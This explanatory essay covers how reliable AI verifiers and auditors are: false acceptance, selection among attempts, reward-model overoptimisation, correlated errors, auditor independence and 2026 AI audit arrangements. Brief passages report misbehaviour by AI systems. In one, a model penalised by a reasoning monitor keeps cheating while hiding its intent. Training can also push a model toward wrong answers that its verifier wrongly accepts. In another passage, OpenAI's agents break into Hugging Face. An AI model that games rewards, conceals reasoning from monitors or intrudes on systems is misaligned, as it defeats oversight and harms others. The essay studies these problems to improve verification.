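| 8 of 8 | 91% |
| 7 of 8 | 68% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 22% |

A single objection was therefore worth taking seriously. If the verifier accepts only proofs that pass all eight checks, about 9% of the proofs it accepts are invalid. Based on the study's other figures, it accepts about 7% of invalid proofs (its false acceptance rate) and about 79% of valid ones.

Human graders also give partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had models grade the 48 results from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements most, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Agreement between the general models and the experts was below 0.70 when the models had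 a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without these aids, the best score was 0.53.

Some models also gave marks that were far too high. Kimi-K2.5 gave about two marks too many on average, even with the marking scheme. Original proofs may be even harder to grade. These 48 proofs were altered copies of the reference solutions, so planted errors were easier to spot by comparison.

Checking proofs one step at a time seems to help models find flaws. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), judges that read whole proofs missed the planted flaws, while a system that checked each deduction found the flaw in all ten invalid proofs. It also rejected three of eleven valid proofs, one for relying on a convention that experts take for granted. With only ten invalid proofs tested, the results are compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to about 26%.

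*QED* (2026) reports a similarly encouraging result for a multi-model system that writes and checks proofs of open problems. Experts accepted all 17 proofs that its verifier had accepted. This doesn't give the verifier's false acceptance rate, which depends on how many invalid proofs the verifier checked.

A model can also translate the proof into Lean so that Lean's kernel can check it. This reduces the need to trust the model's judgement, but a poor translation can make a correct proof fail. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that does this for students' proofs. The system marked 15 of 56 correct proofs as wrong or incomplete.

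### When is judging easier than producing?

A model can judge answers better than it produces them when checking takes less work than searching, or when it has tests or a reference answer to check against. For example, multiplying two numbers to check that they give 8,633 is easier than finding its factors. Even without tests or a reference answer, an older and lighter model can sometimes help a stronger one by choosing among its attempts. When Kwok and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 at each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate rose from 83.1% to 86.5%.

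A verifier loses its advantage over a solver when checking means doing the work again. To check the bare claim that 8,633 is prime, a verifier has to look for a factor, just as a solver would. A written proof gives the verifier steps to check, but finding a flaw in them may take as much insight as writing a correct proof. If a false belief caused the mistake, a verifier with the same belief will probably miss it.

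Kong and colleagues compared how well eleven models wrote and judged proofs, using 31 problems from doctoral qualifying exams. Models that wrote better proofs also rejected more invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they tended to reject more valid proofs too, so writing well barely predicted judging well overall. With only eleven models, the link between writing better proofs and rejecting valid ones could be chance. The writing scores are also less reliable than the judging scores, because they came from a verifier that Kong and colleagues had trained rather than from experts.

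Comparing the percentage of proofs a model writes correctly with the percentage it judges correctly can't show which it does better. Tossing a coin would get half of all verdicts right but wouldn't produce any proofs, so a model that writes 60% of proofs correctly and judges 75% correctly isn't necessarily better at judging. A more informative test is whether the answers a model accepts are right more often than those it rejects. The verifier tested on Humanity's Last Exam, mentioned earlier, barely met even this standard.

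### Choosing among many attempts

Developers often let a model try a problem repeatedly until the verifier accepts an answer. Suppose 10% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 90 correct answers and 45 wrong ones. The first accepted answer therefore has a two-in-three chance of being correct, however many attempts the developer allows.

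| Attempts allowed | Ends with a correct answer | Ends with a wrong answer | Ends with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 4.5% | 86.5% |
| 10 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 50 | 67% | 33% | 0.1% |

More attempts can produce an answer where there was none before, but they don't make the answer more trustworthy. With a sound verifier, the share of correct answers would approach 100%.

When problems differ in difficulty, extra attempts can make accepted answers less likely to be correct. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with 50% of attempts correct, and the other half are hard, with 1% correct. If the model gets one attempt per problem, about 86% of accepted answers are correct, because most of them come from easy problems. If it can keep trying until the verifier accepts an answer, every hard problem also ends up with an accepted answer, usually a wrong one, and only 55% of accepted answers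 are correct.

Generating more attempts and picking the one with the highest score can also raise the chance of picking a wrong answer that the verifier overrates. Suppose the verifier never scores a correct answer above 9 out of 10, but one attempt in a thousand is a wrong answer that it scores 10. The chance that such an answer turns up and wins is about 1% with ten attempts and about 95% with 3,000.

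In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, using a verifier to select among attempts improved success rates, but by much less than perfect selection would have. A perfect selector would have raised GPT-5.5's success rate on Terminal-Bench to 92.1%, and the verifier achieved a little over a third of that improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt from each of three models, it achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement.

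### Training against the verifier

Using a verifier to select among a model's attempts doesn't change the model, but rewarding the model during training for attempts the verifier accepts makes similar attempts more common, including ones the verifier wrongly accepts.

A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. The rates are the same as above, but the wrong attempts the verifier accepts are all of one kind. It accepts that kind every time and rejects every other wrong attempt. In each round of training, each kind of attempt grows in proportion to how often the verifier accepts it.

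| Rounds of training | Attempts that are correct | Attempts the verifier accepts | Wrong attempts the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 67% | 93% | 100% |
| 10 | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| 20 | 21% | 98% | 100% |
| 50 | 1% | 99.9% | 100% |

The first round improves the answers by removing the mistakes that the verifier can detect. After that, the only way to earn more reward is to replace correct answers, which the verifier accepts 90% of the time, with the kind of wrong answer that it always accepts. The acceptance rate keeps rising while the answers get worse. The same verifier's false acceptance rate goes from 5% to 100% because the only wrong answers left are the ones it always accepts.

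The result here depends on how often the verifier accepts the kind of wrong attempt it accepts most readily, not on the average. If that rate had been only 80%, correct attempts would have won in the long run. But a developer who has measured only the average can't know that rate.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimised answers against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of many answers, the curve was close to

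d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and optimising beyond that point does harm.

Yuzhen Huang and colleagues trained a verifier that did well on a fixed set of answers (*Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, 2025). When they used it to train a language model, its rewards eventually rose well above what a separate assessment by GPT-4o justified. Its good score on the fixed set had not shown that it would stay reliable during training.

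In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model continued to cheat but stopped revealing its intention, so the monitor missed most of the cheating and its verdicts became less informative.

Training with an imperfect verifier can still be useful. Liu and colleagues report that models trained with their verifier did better on competition mathematics than models trained with a program that matches answers by fixed rules. In 2026 Kwok and colleagues added their verifier's score to a reward for completing the task. A robot-control model then reached the same success rates in a little over half as many steps, and its final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. A model learning mathematics needed only about 10% fewer steps. In both cases, part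 of the reward still depended on the true outcome, so a high verifier score was not enough to earn the full reward.

Even without any training, text written for the purpose can deceive language-model judges.

### When a measured error rate applies

A developer can rely on a trained verifier's error rates only for the kind of task on which they were measured. xVerify-9B-C's accuracy fell from 91% to 79% when only the collection of answers changed. For a new use, the developer needs to measure the error rates again on a sample of the answers the verifier will see, including difficult ones.

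The standard for those answers must come from somewhere other than the model. Ospanov and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate a second set of flawed proofs, and excluded it from their tests because models tend to grade their own output too favourably. The other models' grades matched the intended grades more closely on this set than on the human-made one, by about 0.07 in kappa, so a test made by a model may also be too easy.

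Human labels need checking too. The two experts in Ospanov and colleagues' study gave the same grade to only 58% of the solutions. When Qi and colleagues made their checks stricter, they found 67 cases in which the human labels were out of date.

Finally, the developer has to measure a verifier's reliability again when the judged system changes. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had models write small Python programs to predict whether an answer was right, then refined the programs on answers from GPT-4.1. On a test of how well models call software functions, refinement raised the score of GPT-5.4's programs from 30.1 to 85.1 out of 100. On answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same programs scored 49.7 before and after refinement. The drop between answering models was much smaller for programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for a test of following instructions, which scored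 81.5 on GPT-4.1's answers and 79.5 on Flash-Lite's. Part of the drop in the first case may be due to fitting, since the 85.1 was measured on the answers used for refinement.

Training keeps changing the model being judged, so a measurement of the verifier's false acceptance rate made at the start soon goes out of date. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 wrong answers from the current version of the model, and the verifier must reject all of them. Somebody other than the verifier has to establish that the answers are wrong.

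## How much does it matter that verifiers are independent?

A second verifier adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, or if it has the same reason to approve. Two honest referees who share a misconception will both accept the same faulty proof, because their errors are not independent. Verifiers can also lack independence of interests. Two inspectors who depend on a factory's fees may both see what is wrong there and keep quiet.

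### What a panel of three can add

Suppose that three verifiers each accept 90% of compliant systems and 5% of faulty ones. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three accept a faulty system is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. The chance that at least two of them accept it is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The table compares several rules for combining verifiers' verdicts. The last column gives the factor by which an acceptance multiplies the odds that a system is compliant.

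| The panel accepts if | Compliant systems accepted | Faulty systems accepted | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular verifier accepts | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| At least one of the three accepts | 99.9% | 14% | 7 |
| A majority accepts | 97% | 0.7% | 134 |
| All three accept | 73% | 0.01% | About 5,800 |

A majority vote does better than a single verifier on both faulty and compliant systems. Requiring unanimity accepts far fewer faulty systems but rejects more than a quarter of the compliant ones. If the three verifiers always make the same errors, every rule gives the same result as the first row, and the extra two verifiers are a waste of money.

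Most real panels fall in between, and even a small overlap in what the verifiers miss greatly increases the share of faulty systems the panel accepts. Suppose that one faulty system in a hundred has a fault that all three verifiers miss. On the other 99 their errors are independent, and each verifier still accepts 5% of faulty systems overall. Unanimity now wrongly accepts about 1% of faulty systems, which is 80 times the earlier figure. Adding more verifiers with the same blind spot cannot bring this below 1%. Testing the verifiers one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each has the same error rates as before.

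### Condorcet's theorem

The classic argument for large panels comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published a theorem about juries in 1785. An odd number n of voters choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each voter is right with the same probability p, and their votes are independent. The majority is then right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

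where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. If p is above one half (and below 1), this probability rises towards 1 as the panel grows. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0. With p = 0.6, three voters are right about 65% of the time and 101 voters about 98% of the time.

For verifiers, the condition on p has to hold for faulty systems considered on their own. In the test by Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. If 101 verifiers had that rate and made independent errors, a majority vote would accept about 99% of the invalid proofs. Requiring unanimity would stop nearly all of them, but fewer than 2% of valid proofs would get through, since each verifier accepts 96% of those.

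### Programs that failed together

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to meet. Engineers assumed it when they proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system uses the majority result. Some systems used two programs and compared their results. On the Airbus A310, the wing flap software disconnected if its two programs disagreed by too much, and railway signals in the Gothenburg area of Sweden turned red if theirs disagreed.

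*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

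The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed more than once in a thousand tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have predicted about 127. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Their published counts also show how much a vote would have helped.

| | Failures per million tests |
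|---|---|
| One program, on average | 702 |
| At least two out of three programs chosen at random | 37 |
| The same, if the programs had failed independently | About 1 |

Three programs would have been about 19 times as reliable as one. An engineer who assumed they were independent would have expected them to be more than 600 times as reliable, and would have badly overestimated the system's safety.

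The shared faults were honest mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one remembered that three points lie on a line if the angle between them is zero but forgot that they also do if it is 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the shared mistakes.

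Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder for everyone. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown mathematically that this alone is enough to make failures coincide. Let θ be the probability that a separately written program fails on a given input. It varies from input to input. Two such programs both fail on a random input with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

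The first term on the right is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second, the variance of θ, is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose one input in a hundred makes half of all programs fail, and the other inputs make none fail. The average program then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as often. This can happen even if the programmers have never met or read the same textbook.

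Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misrepresenting it. The experiment used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson had said that their result didn't mean the method never works.

Further testing can't show whether programs fail independently in the most critical systems. If two programs each fail about once in 32,000 hours and are independent, they will fail together about once in a billion hours. Confirming that rate would take billions of hours of testing, as it would for a single program with the same failure rate, and the second program was supposed to make such testing unnecessary. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments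 can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to take it as an axiom.

For decades, only safety-critical engineering used N-version programming, because writing a program several times was expensive. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the method again.

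### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Several versions of a program from one language model, or several models that judge the same answer, may have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, along with 20 models that scored résumés. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time, and two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection did so 99.87% of the time.

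The errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated. This is inconvenient for developers, who would naturally choose the most accurate models as verifiers. Part of the correlation may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys, because good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

A verifier that only accepts or rejects has just one way to be wrong, so two mistaken verifiers always agree. The value of a panel depends on how often its members are mistaken about the same system. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

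Weak models can lower a panel's accuracy even when their errors are independent, but that can't fully explain this result unless most of the 15 models were very weak. With independent errors, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 95% of the questions.

Shared errors also affect models that judge other models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A judge can have this bias without recognising the other model or having any stake in its success, because it marks as correct the errors it would make itself.

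*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) analyses how a model weighs an outside source's answer against its own view. The source's errors become the model's at a rate equal to the source's error rate multiplied by the average chance that the model adopts one of its wrong answers. The model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer that it already found plausible. For example, a source might be wrong 10% of the time, and the model might adopt 60% of the wrong answers it finds plausible and 10% of those it finds implausible. The source would then corrupt 6% of the model's answers if all its errors were plausible to the model but only 1% if all were implausible, even though a test of the source's accuracy would give the same result in both cases.

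A weaker verifier can be a better second check than a copy of the first. If one verifier misses 5% of faults, adding a copy of it still leaves 5% undetected. Adding one that misses 20%, independently of the first, reduces this to 1% (5% × 20%). This multiplication is valid only for accidental faults, because a prover that searches for weaknesses can combine them, as happened in the Collatz disproof.

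### Combining weak verifiers

A majority vote gives a poor verifier as much influence as a good one. Weighting the votes by accuracy would be better, but measuring accuracy normally requires known answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, a method that estimates most of what it needs from the pattern of agreement among the verifiers. It puts their scores on a common scale, drops the worst verifiers and combines the remaining scores into one weighted score.

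The simplest version of this idea needs three verifiers with independent errors, each right more than half of the time and equally accurate on compliant and faulty systems. For each pair, let c be the share of systems on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. For each verifier, let a be the share of correct verdicts minus the share of wrong ones. Independence implies that c₁₂ = a₁a₂, and likewise for the other pairs, so

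a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

Suppose the verifiers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Verifiers 1 and 2 will agree on 74% of systems, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. These figures give c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24. The formula then gives a₁ = 0.8, which corresponds to 90% accuracy for verifier 1, without using any correct answers.

But if verifiers 2 and 3 share errors, they will agree more often. Suppose they agree on 80% of systems, though each is as accurate as before. The formula now estimates accuracy at 75% for verifier 1, 97% for verifier 2 and 82% for verifier 3. The shared errors have inflated the estimates for verifiers 2 and 3, so verifier 1, the best of the three, ranks last. A developer can guard against this by checking the estimates on a modest sample of systems with known answers.

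The approach can work well. Weaver used Llama 3.3 70B to generate answers and models of at most that size to judge them. It averaged 87.7% accuracy on reasoning and mathematics problems, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini are both old models now. The test measured whether Weaver could pick out a good answer from many, which is easier than deciding whether any of them is right.

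### Who the verifier answers to

This arithmetic doesn't help if the verifiers don't want to find the fault. Standards bodies have long classified verifiers by their interests. In first-party assessment, the supplier checks its own product. In second-party assessment, a customer or someone else with an interest in using the product checks it, as when a supermarket inspects one of its farm suppliers. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of both the supplier and the user.

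ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, makes a similar distinction in its 2012 edition.

| Type | Relationship to the things it inspects |
|---|---|
| A | Independent of everyone who designs, makes, supplies, buys, owns, uses or maintains them |
| B | A separate part of an organisation that does one of these things, inspecting only for that organisation |
| C | Part of such an organisation but free to inspect for others, provided that nobody both makes and inspects the same item |

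These types describe ownership and division of work. They don't settle who pays, and a type A body can still depend on one client for most of its income. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems and software, divides independence into three parts:

- Technical independence means that the verifiers did not help develop the system. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools where they can.
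- Managerial independence means that they belong to a separate organisation, decide for themselves what to examine and how, and can report without the developers' approval.
- Financial independence means that someone outside the development organisation controls their budget, so the developers can't stop an awkward investigation by cutting its funds.

Technical independence mainly protects against shared errors, because a verifier who learned about the system from its developers may also have learned their mistakes. Managerial and financial independence protect against conflicts of interest.

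### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on conflicts of interest comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order there had required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year, and the factories chose and paid their auditors. The rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory and let the regulator withdraw the licence of an auditor who cheated. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

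In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 factories.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
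| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well the readings matched the repeat checks |

Under the usual system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below it. Because the 29% is a share of all readings, including those from factories that complied, the auditors' false acceptance rate must have been at least as high. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest reduced it most.

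Under the old rules, requiring three auditors for each factory would not have ensured accurate reports, because a factory could have hired three who all reported what it wanted. Their agreement would have looked like confirmation.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If a factory can pick its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when someone repeats the measurements. If the fee is too low, a randomly assigned auditor still can't afford to do the work. If nobody repeats the measurements, a factory can bribe an auditor whatever the official fee is. They caution that the result may not apply to other industries or countries.

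### Outside auditors for AI developers

AI companies and governments faced the same design questions in 2026, and mostly let the company choose its auditor. Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers when it passed SB 315. From 2028, these developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have technical expertise and follow accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer pays, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, notes that the fee can't depend on the result and that the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer.

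The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that developers must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. According to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft, the public gets a redacted report within 30 days.

The specification is a weaker point, because the developer writes much of it. The audit covers compliance with the part of the law on "frontier AI frameworks", which are developers' own published plans for managing catastrophic risks (DLA Piper, 2026). An auditor could therefore truthfully report full compliance with a feeble plan.

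California considered a different approach in SB 813, a 2025 bill that proposed having the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits. Developers could still have chosen their certifier if the attorney general licensed several, but the attorney general could have withdrawn the licence of one that was too lenient. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct, and limits on taking a job with a company they had just audited. As of July 2026, however, neither California nor New York required independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

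There was no federal requirement either. On 29 September, executives of six companies signed an accord at the White House pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, what access they would have and whom they would report to.

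Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further in public. In September, their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that METR had begun work. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly object to the redactions. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing biological and chemical weapons risks, needs Anthropic's approval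 to publish.

METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *Featured Research* page, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. This makes it close to financially independent, but it can't do the work without a company's permission. Even so, in May METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI doing AI research, and published its finding that the evidence, which included a staff survey, did not adequately support the conclusion. An evaluator chosen by the company can therefore disagree with it openly, though one critical review is not enough to establish how often evaluators hold back.

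Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to defend as independent. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees. Still, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

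OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and gave each a separate task.

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
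| Goodfire | The internals of models during training |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed.

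*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Zvi welcomes the assessments but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

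Goodfire doesn't look much like a type A inspector under ISO/IEC 17020. Its researchers will help OpenAI debug and improve its models, and OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings. This work may be very useful, but it is partly development.

What evaluators can find also depends on what employees feel free to tell them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Other employees who believe them may say less in interviews, whatever access evaluators have by contract.

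Unlike the Gujarat reforms, these arrangements all let the developer choose the verifier, which is a weakness. In Illinois, the auditor's fee doesn't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. None of the arrangements assigns evaluators at random or has a second team repeat a sample of their work. A state could add both measures without changing what the auditors examine.

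The reforms would be difficult to copy exactly for AI evaluation. The trial could draw on dozens of qualified audit firms, while only a handful of small organisations evaluate the most advanced AI models. Even evaluators with no conflict of interest can be wrong. Anyone with the right equipment can remeasure a factory's emissions, but evaluators have no standard way to measure whether a model will follow its developers' intentions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about situations outside the test.

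Verifiers can also share errors with the systems they evaluate. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. If such agents run on the model under investigation or a closely related one, they may overlook the same things it does, even if the people using them are independent.
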